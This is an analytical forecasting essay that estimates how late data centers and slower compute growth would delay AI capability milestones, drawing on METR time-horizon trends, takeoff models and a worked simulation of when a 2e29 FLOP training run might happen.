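If the leveling off in the Llama and Qwen data were real, the delay would be much longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

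These are all effects of slower growth. If compute is instead delayed once, by one year, the same equations give a one-year delay in capability, after a transition of some months in which algorithms continue to improve on existing chips.

#### What if labor matters too?

The second equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than labor, limits algorithmic progress. They note that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

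Another version of the forecast includes human researchers as an input. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year. If that continued, halving compute growth would lower time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, and a one-year chip delay would set time horizons back 10 or 11 months. If a compute slowdown also slowed hiring, the reduction in time horizon growth would again be close to 50%.

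AI systems that do research could make a much larger difference. Under the same estimates, if AI made the supply of research labor grow 10x a year, time horizons would nearly double each year even with no growth in compute.

### Faster progress since 2024

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow 10x a year, compared with 3.3x on the seven-month trend.

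If time horizons grew in proportion to compute, growth in developers' compute would have had to speed up from 3x or 4x a year to between 8x and 15x. It has stayed below that range. OpenAI's spending has grown 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x, as given earlier, and because chips have become cheaper, their computing power has grown about 4.2x and 5.6x. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, such growth would shorten the doubling time of time horizons to about six months for OpenAI and five for Anthropic. Compute therefore explains at most part of the acceleration.

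The speed-up began before AI could have contributed much to research. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the change to the arrival of reasoning models, when developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute to run each model. One of its four measures, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of task.

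*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, argued that developers made this progress with almost no extra compute, because reinforcement learning used only a small part of their training compute. After two years at the faster pace, time horizons were about ten times longer than on the old trend, which put them two years ahead of it. That lead would offset a two-year hardware delay. The essay predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of training compute. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

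METR also spent 11 weeks investigating progress inside Anthropic. It found that the company's combined benchmark score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Other assumptions about task difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. This is the most direct evidence against strict proportionality, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

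The effect of a chip delay on AI capability depends on whether the extra progress needs chips. If it doesn't, compute now drives only about half of the growth in time horizons (3.6 ÷ 7), and a one-year chip delay sets capability back about six months. But reinforcement learning needs chips, and so do AI systems that do research. If all the extra progress depended on new capacity, the delay would still set capability back a full year.

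#### How far to trust the horizons

Errors in METR's human completion times probably didn't cause the acceleration. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertain times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the current rate.

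Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem that matters more for the power law. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A slope fitted across this easier range could overstate how much extra compute will help at longer time horizons. The easier range can't explain the latest progress, however, because the best models had already reached about an hour by March 2025.

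Benchmark tasks may not resemble real work, which is a larger source of doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. A factor of 33 is about 18 months of progress at the current pace, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

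This gap can determine whether a compute slowdown matters. In November, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. Reaching a month of work, about 167 hours, would take 2.6 more doublings, or until about September 2027 at the current pace. In Whitfill and colleagues' projection, compute growth doesn't slow until 2028, so the slowdown wouldn't delay this milestone. If models' time horizon on real research tasks is 18 months behind, it would reach the same level around early 2029 at the current pace, and the slowdown would push that date back.

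### Models in which AI speeds up research

Several models include the feedback that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. Two earlier ones are the Full Takeoff Model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and Epoch AI's GATE. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Project's own model, describes both.

Davidson's model and GATE start with a brain-based estimate of the compute needed to train an AI that can do everything people can. They divide AI research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute rises from the level needed for 20% of tasks to the level needed for all. The automated work improves algorithms, which raises effective compute further.

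Developers need chips for training, for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. A chip delay affects all three, but human researchers keep working, so a one-year delay sets AI capability back by at most a year.

Other inputs can affect a forecast far more than a compute delay. Davidson's model originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any human job) in 2040. Compute then grew and algorithms improved faster than expected, and with the newer data the model's median is in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

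#### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model starts from METR's time horizon trend instead of a comparison with the brain. It forecasts three stages. The first is an Automated Coder, which can do all of a leading developer's coding. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments ("research taste"). The third is superintelligence. The model allows for slower growth in compute and staff, faster research through automation, and time horizon doublings that get easier as tasks get longer.

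Using median settings in its newer model, the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than in the model behind AI 2027. It attributed about one year of the delay to slower growth in the leading company's compute and workforce, about one to counting experiment compute as an input, about two to a smaller research speed-up from early AI systems, and the last year to revised settings.

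The AI Futures Project also estimated how slower growth would affect the "takeoff" in AI 2027, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence. Progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so the project first moved the takeoff from 2027 to late 2027 through mid-2029. It set its model to reproduce those dates without a slowdown, then added the expected slowdown in the growth of training compute and human labor. This moved the takeoff to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

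Takeoff therefore starts at least half a year later and ends about a year later. The calculation doesn't separate compute from labor, so forecasters can't attribute the whole shift to late hardware. It also leaves out AI's effect on chip research, which would shorten takeoff.

#### Updates in 2026

The model's dates have since moved earlier, mostly because of faster progress. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expected an Automated Coder in 2030 and a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2031. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon required at 80% reliability from three years to one.

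The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added ways to use coding speed-ups and company revenue to estimate the effective compute needed. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

METR's investigation of Anthropic caused a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that overall AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. When they keep only the model runs that match the 1.7x speed-up, the median arrival date is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

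In less than a year, Kokotajlo's expected date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved about four years earlier, while the model's slowdown in compute and labor had added only about one year. Someone correcting an older forecast for late hardware should therefore first check whether it uses current data on AI progress.

The effect of a delay also depends on when it occurs. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a data center that slips from late 2028 to late 2029 can't delay that arrival, but it could slow the progress that follows.

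### Would scarce compute stop a software-driven acceleration?

Once AI does most AI research, the number of AI researchers can grow very fast, while chips arrive only as quickly as fabs and data centers allow. If research needs large experiments, the extra researchers would soon be waiting for compute. People who expect this think chip delays would directly slow the takeoff. Others think AI researchers would find enough improvements to keep progress accelerating on existing chips.

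Epoch AI has made the case for a bottleneck with a standard economic formula. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Davidson argues against a hard limit, uses the same formula:

speed of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

K is compute and L is research labor, and both start at 1. ρ measures how well one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, even unlimited labor can't raise the speed above K × 2^(−1/ρ).

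The second column below follows Davidson's calculation. The third column applies the formula to a developer that is a year behind schedule. If compute grows 4x a year, that developer has a quarter of the compute it planned to have.

| ρ | Maximum speed with planned compute | Maximum speed with a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2x | 0.5x |
| −0.4 | 6x | 1.4x |
| −0.2 | 32x | 8x |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

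A study of US manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that complementarity this strong would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold. In that case, a one-year chip delay would remove nearly all the benefit of automated research until the chips arrived.

Davidson considers manufacturing a poor guide because AI researchers can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make each one more efficient, while a washing machine factory can't replace its machines with smaller trials. Economic estimates also cover changes in the number of workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. These estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, far less than it would in a takeoff.

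Skeptics can reply that small experiments are not enough, because some methods work only at large scale. Davidson answers that for a decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's compute. Developers could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of their largest models, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would let progress accelerate a long way before compute became a serious limit. Even so, he gives only a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute will rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. In the median case of the AI Futures Model, as of December 2025, improving research taste alone wasn't enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, because each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last. But successive doublings got faster in 38% of the model's simulations.

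METR's findings at Anthropic fit Davidson's view somewhat better. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If software provided half of past progress and compute's contribution hasn't changed, a 1.7x overall speed-up from AI means software is improving about 2.4 times as fast. That is above the 2x limit for a ρ of −1, though the comparison is loose because Anthropic's compute also grew. It is well below the 6x limit for a ρ of −0.4, so we can't yet tell whether Epoch AI's manufacturing estimate is too pessimistic.

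### Delays under each model

The table compares a one-year hardware delay with a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2x a year, except where it gives a modeler's own projection. Asterisks mark figures calculated from the models' equations and the growth rates above. Unmarked figures are the modelers' results.

| Model | One-time delay of one year | Slower compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 3x a year regardless of compute | 7 months* | Remaining time to a milestone rises 39%* |
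| Whitfill and colleagues, main model | 1 year* | Time horizon growth halves; one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029 under OpenAI's forecast |
| The same, with human researchers | 10 to 11 months* | Time horizon growth falls about 45% |
| The same as the main model, but compute growth drops to 1.7x on a fixed date | 2.6 years if the lost year comes before that date* | Already included |
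| METR's 3.6-month trend, if the extra progress needs no new chips | 6 months* | Time horizon growth falls about 26%* |
| Davidson's model and GATE | 1 year at most* | Later dates, by more if compute is a bottleneck* |
| AI Futures Model | 1 year at most* | With slower labor growth, takeoff in mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead of late 2027 to mid-2029 |

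## A full adjustment, worked from start to finish

The largest known training run is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and released in July 2025. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would be 400 times larger. This example estimates when a developer will release a model trained with that much compute.

Without adjustment, the date depends only on the growth rate. It is late October 2029 at 4x a year, December 2030 at 3x and January 2032 at 2.5x. The example uses 4x, the low end of Epoch AI's interval for the trend. The slips, probabilities and alternative growth rates below are illustrative. The evidence in earlier sections supports their rough size, but readers with better figures can use those instead.

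### Delay at the host site

The trend already includes some delay, assumed here to be three months. The site that hosts the run will probably open later than its owner promised, most likely by a few months but possibly by two years. A developer can recover two months of any remaining delay with always-available workarounds, such as older chips or on-site power.

| Site opens late by | Probability (illustrative) | After removing 3 months already in the trend | After workarounds |
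|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 10% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 30% | 3 | 1 |
| 12 months | 25% | 9 | 7 |
| 24 months | 5% | 21 | 19 |

The average slip is about seven months, but the average correction is under three. A site that opens on time is three months ahead of the trend, because the trend is based on past sites, which usually opened late.

The table has no penalty for the site's size. Colossus 2 took longer to build than Colossus 1, but SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) found that among 138 US projects due in 2025, large campuses often went up as fast as smaller sites or faster. SynMax recommends dropping the size penalty from forecasts. None of those projects was close to the size this run needs, so the table allows for a long slip instead.

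### Paths for growth

Compute growth of 4x a year looks sustainable for now. In May, Epoch AI's Josh You cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, enough for about another year of 4x growth. But once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year to keep their compute growing at that rate.

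The example gives slower growth a 60% probability. The slowdown is equally likely to start at the beginning of 2028, when growth slows in OpenAI's own compute projection, or a year later. If it happens, there is a 75% chance that growth falls to 2.5x, in line with recent chip sales, and a 25% chance that it falls to 1.7x, as it might if companies could spend only their operating cash flow. The example also includes a 15% chance that supply exceeds forecasts and growth rises to 5x in 2027.

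| Growth path | Probability (illustrative) | Date of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP before site delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5x from 2027 | 15% | June 2029 |
| 4x throughout | 25% | October 2029 |
| 2.5x from 2029 | 22.5% | March 2030 |
| 2.5x from 2028 | 22.5% | October 2030 |
| 1.7x from 2029 | 7.5% | February 2031 |
| 1.7x from 2028 | 7.5% | October 2032 |

The 4x path already depends on workarounds that run out, such as taking a larger share of the world's chips, to continue while supply grows more slowly. Subtracting them from the site's delay as well would count them twice.

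### The simulation

Six growth paths and five slips give only 30 combinations, so the calculation can cover all of them instead of sampling at random, and it fits in a spreadsheet.

```
for each growth path:
    for each site slip:
        delay = slip - 3
        if delay > 0:
            delay = max(0, delay - 2)
        weight = path probability * slip probability
        date = date the path reaches 2e29 FLOP + delay
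        compute_2028 = path's compute at (end of 2028 - delay)
        compute_2030 = path's compute at (end of 2030 - delay)
        save date, compute_2028, compute_2030 and weight

sort each result from low to high and add up the weights
read off the values where the total reaches 10%, 50% and 90%
```

The delay moves each path later by its own length, including the start of any slowdown.

| Result | Unadjusted, 4x a year | Adjusted median | 80% range |
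|---|---|---|---|
| Date of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | October 2029 | May 2030 | July 2029 to October 2031 |
| Largest run by end of 2028 (FLOP) | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | 5.0 × 10²⁸ | 2.3 × 10²⁸ to 8.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Largest run by end of 2030 (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 3.7 × 10²⁹ | 9.4 × 10²⁸ to 2.2 × 10³⁰ |

The median date moves seven months later. The chance of reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 30% by the end of 2029 and 76% by the end of 2030. The adjustment lowers the 2028 figure by about a fifth and the 2030 figure by almost two thirds, because the effect of slower growth accumulates over time.

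### Checking the result against chips and power

A forecast like this can imply more hardware than anyone could install. The first version of the scenarios in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) required too much power in 2030, so Epoch AI cut the projected cost of that year's largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion.

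Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At the same efficiency, a run 400 times larger would need 98 billion H100-hours, which would take all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 nearly seven months. If the run lasts 8.6 months, the longest that Epoch AI considers worthwhile, it needs about 16 million H100e, or perhaps 8 million if the developer trains at 8 bits. The largest site now planned, Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 4.5 million H100e.

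To release the model in May 2030, the developer would have to start the run around September 2029. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes 2.1 years to build, so construction would have to begin by about August 2027. The developer could also link several smaller sites.

The 2028 median is close to the physical limit. A training run of that size would need about 25 billion H100-hours, which would occupy all of Fairwater Wisconsin for seven and a half months. The site should be complete in the second quarter of 2028, so the run would barely finish that year unless the developer used 8-bit arithmetic or added other sites.

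Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives a central estimate of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP for chip supply in 2030. The unadjusted projection of 10³⁰ FLOP is slightly above that estimate, and the adjusted median is well below it. The top of the range, 2.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is just above Epoch AI's highest estimate for US power supply, so a forecaster should cap the range at 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### The missing runs since Grok 4

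The example assumes that the size of the largest run has kept growing since July 2025, though no larger run is publicly known. On the 4x path, it should have reached 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by now. The simulation's median date for the first 10²⁸ FLOP run is September 2027. Epoch AI's 2025 scenarios put that run in 2028 in the median case and in 2027 only in the aggressive case.

Late hardware doesn't explain the gap, because Colossus 2 could complete a run of 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 50 days at Grok 4's efficiency. Developers may have kept larger runs secret or used their chips for experiments instead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, on the need to get the algorithms right before paying for a long run. A developer whose algorithms are ready could therefore return to the trend with a single run.

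If the largest run is still 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 and grows at the example's rates from there, the median date becomes June 2032, with an 80% range from September 2030 to December 2034. The 17-month gap delays the median date by 25 months because more of the remaining growth then happens after the slowdown.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. For growth before the slowdown, the path where supply beats forecasts stays one step higher, at 6x or 4x.

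| Input | Values tried | Median date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | On trend since Grok 4, or 5 × 10²⁶ in December 2026 | May 2030 or June 2032 | 25 months |
| Growth before any slowdown | 5x or 3x | September 2029 or July 2031 | 22 months |
| Growth after the slowdown | 3x or 1.7x | February 2030 or February 2031 | 12 months |
| Start of the slowdown | A year later or earlier | December 2029 or November 2030 | 10 months |
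| Probability of a slowdown | 30% or 90% | December 2029 or October 2030 | 10 months |
| Site slips | Halved or doubled | March or November 2030 | 7 months |
| Delay already in the trend | 6 months or none | March or August 2030 | 5 months |
| Delay recovered by workarounds | Up to 6 months or none | March or July 2030 | 4 months |
| Probability that supply beats forecasts | 30% or none | April or May 2030 | 1 month |

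Doubling every site's delay moves the median by only five months. Someone with a week to improve this forecast should work on the estimates of recent training run sizes and the growth rate before collecting more satellite images of late buildings.

The order of the inputs depends partly on how widely the test varies each one. The same is true of Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, where hardware efficiency and run length mattered little because their uncertainty covered a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in 2030.

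### The trillion-dollar cluster

At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, a single installation costing $1 trillion would have about 33 GW of facility power. Fairwater Wisconsin is the nearest starting point, at about $80 billion in spring 2028, so the cost of the largest site has to rise 12.5-fold to reach $1 trillion.

Fabs need a larger correction here than in the first example. AI chip production has grown mostly by taking over existing wafer capacity, so past growth includes little delay from building new fabs. The table therefore adds a full year for late fabs and subtracts nothing for delay already included in past growth.

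| Yearly growth in cost of largest site | Probability (illustrative) | $1 trillion reached, with one year for late fabs |
|---|---|---|
| 3x, the past trend in Epoch AI's scenarios | 15% | September 2031 |
| 2.3x, the recent trend in site power | 15% | May 2032 |
| 1.8x, with longer lead times | 30% | September 2033 |
| 1.23x, in line with operating cash flow | 25% | 2041 |
| No growth | 15% | Never |

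The median is September 2033, and there is a 40% chance that nobody builds the cluster before 2041. The 80% range starts in September 2031 but has no upper end, because the chance of "never" is above 10%. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a date around 2035, but that date is for all the compute one company uses rather than a single site.

Finance is the most important input. Removing the year added for fabs moves the median by exactly one year, but raising the combined probability of the last two rows from 40% to 55% moves the median from 2033 to 2041.

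Those two rows are worth taking seriously. Vanguard's consensus figures put hyperscaler spending at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly flat through 2030. A $1 trillion cluster built over three years would use about 30% of that each year. According to The Next Web, Amazon's free cash flow fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier. Even Stargate, at $500 billion, is spread over seven US sites, and Epoch AI notes that one of its host towns, Lordstown, has banned further data centers.

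Analysts have underestimated this spending before, so the first row shouldn't be zero. But in Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, which includes a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030, training alone needs about 700 GW worldwide. Epoch AI expected all AI data centers to have around 100 GW by then.

### Common errors and how to spot them

A forecaster can detect whether a delay has been counted twice by applying the correction to a past date. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4x a year already gives a figure about a quarter below the compute estimate for GPT-4, and subtracting another six months of growth leaves less than 40% of that estimate. In the example above, forgetting the three months of delay already in the trend would move the median from May to August 2030.

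**Treating announcements as medians.** About half of all projects should beat a true median date, so if no project on a list ever opens early, the listed dates are promises rather than medians. Setting every site slip in the example to zero moves the median earlier, to December 2029. Real medians can also be out of date. SynMax found that median build times in its 2025 data were five months shorter than in its older baseline, so a forecaster using the old median would predict opening dates that are too late.

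**Treating all slips as independent** is an error that usually shows up as a range that narrows whenever the forecaster adds another site, followed by several sites missing their dates together. In the example, one site has a 30% chance of being at least a year late. If a developer has three such sites and their slips are independent, the chance that all three are at least a year late is under 3%. If a single turbine shortage causes all the long slips, that chance is still 30%.

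**Correcting only downward** is an error that shows up as repeated revisions in the same direction, as when analysts kept raising their estimates of 2026 AI spending. Removing the faster path from the example moves the early end of the range from July to October 2029 but leaves the median in May 2030, so the error is easy to miss in the median.

### When to update the forecast

Each threshold below matches a change tested in the sensitivity table, so the last column gives the new median without another calculation. The thresholds are illustrative too.

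| Published series | Latest value | Threshold | Change to make | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No model of 10²⁷ FLOP by June 1, 2027 | Restart from the largest known run | June 2032 or later |
| Compute spending by Anthropic and OpenAI | Growing 4x and 3x a year | Both below 2x for two quarters | Use 3x growth before the slowdown | July 2031 |
| Computing power of chips sold | Growing 2.5x a year | Below 2x over four quarters | Use 1.7x after the slowdown | February 2031 |
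| The same | The same | Above 3x over four quarters | Use 3x after the slowdown | February 2030 |
| Consensus for hyperscaler spending in 2027 | $1.1 trillion | Below $950 billion | Raise the probability of a slowdown to 90% | October 2030 |
| Five leading developers' share of world compute | 38% at end of 2025 | Above 65% at end of 2026 | Start the slowdown a year earlier | November 2030 |
| Largest data center | 1.5 million H100e | None above 3.5 million by July 2028 | Double the site slips | November 2030 |

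The first threshold comes from a public forecasting question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). RAND will resolve the question using developers' statements or, if there are none, Epoch AI's estimates. On the 4x path, the first 10²⁷ FLOP model was projected for the start of 2026. Given the margins of error, a single estimate just above or below the threshold is weak evidence that a model did or didn't cross it.

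Spending is easier to follow. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If spending doubles each year and chips get about 1.5x cheaper, computing power would grow 3x a year, which is the reason for the threshold.

For chip sales, four quarters is the shortest sensible period, because a weak quarter could be a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in Epoch AI's figures. The spending threshold is $950 billion because, at that level, capital spending would grow about 23% a year, no faster than operating cash flow has.

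If the leading developers' compute grew 4x in 2026 while the world's grew 2.6x, their share would reach about 58%. A share above 65% would mean they are running out of chips to take from other users sooner than the example assumes.

Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin should both have passed 3.5 million H100e by July 2028, so if neither has, both are late. Satellite images can give an earlier warning. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, but postpones the date if the cooling or power equipment isn't there by then. If that happens at either site, a forecaster can lengthen the assumed delay for that site months before its official opening date.
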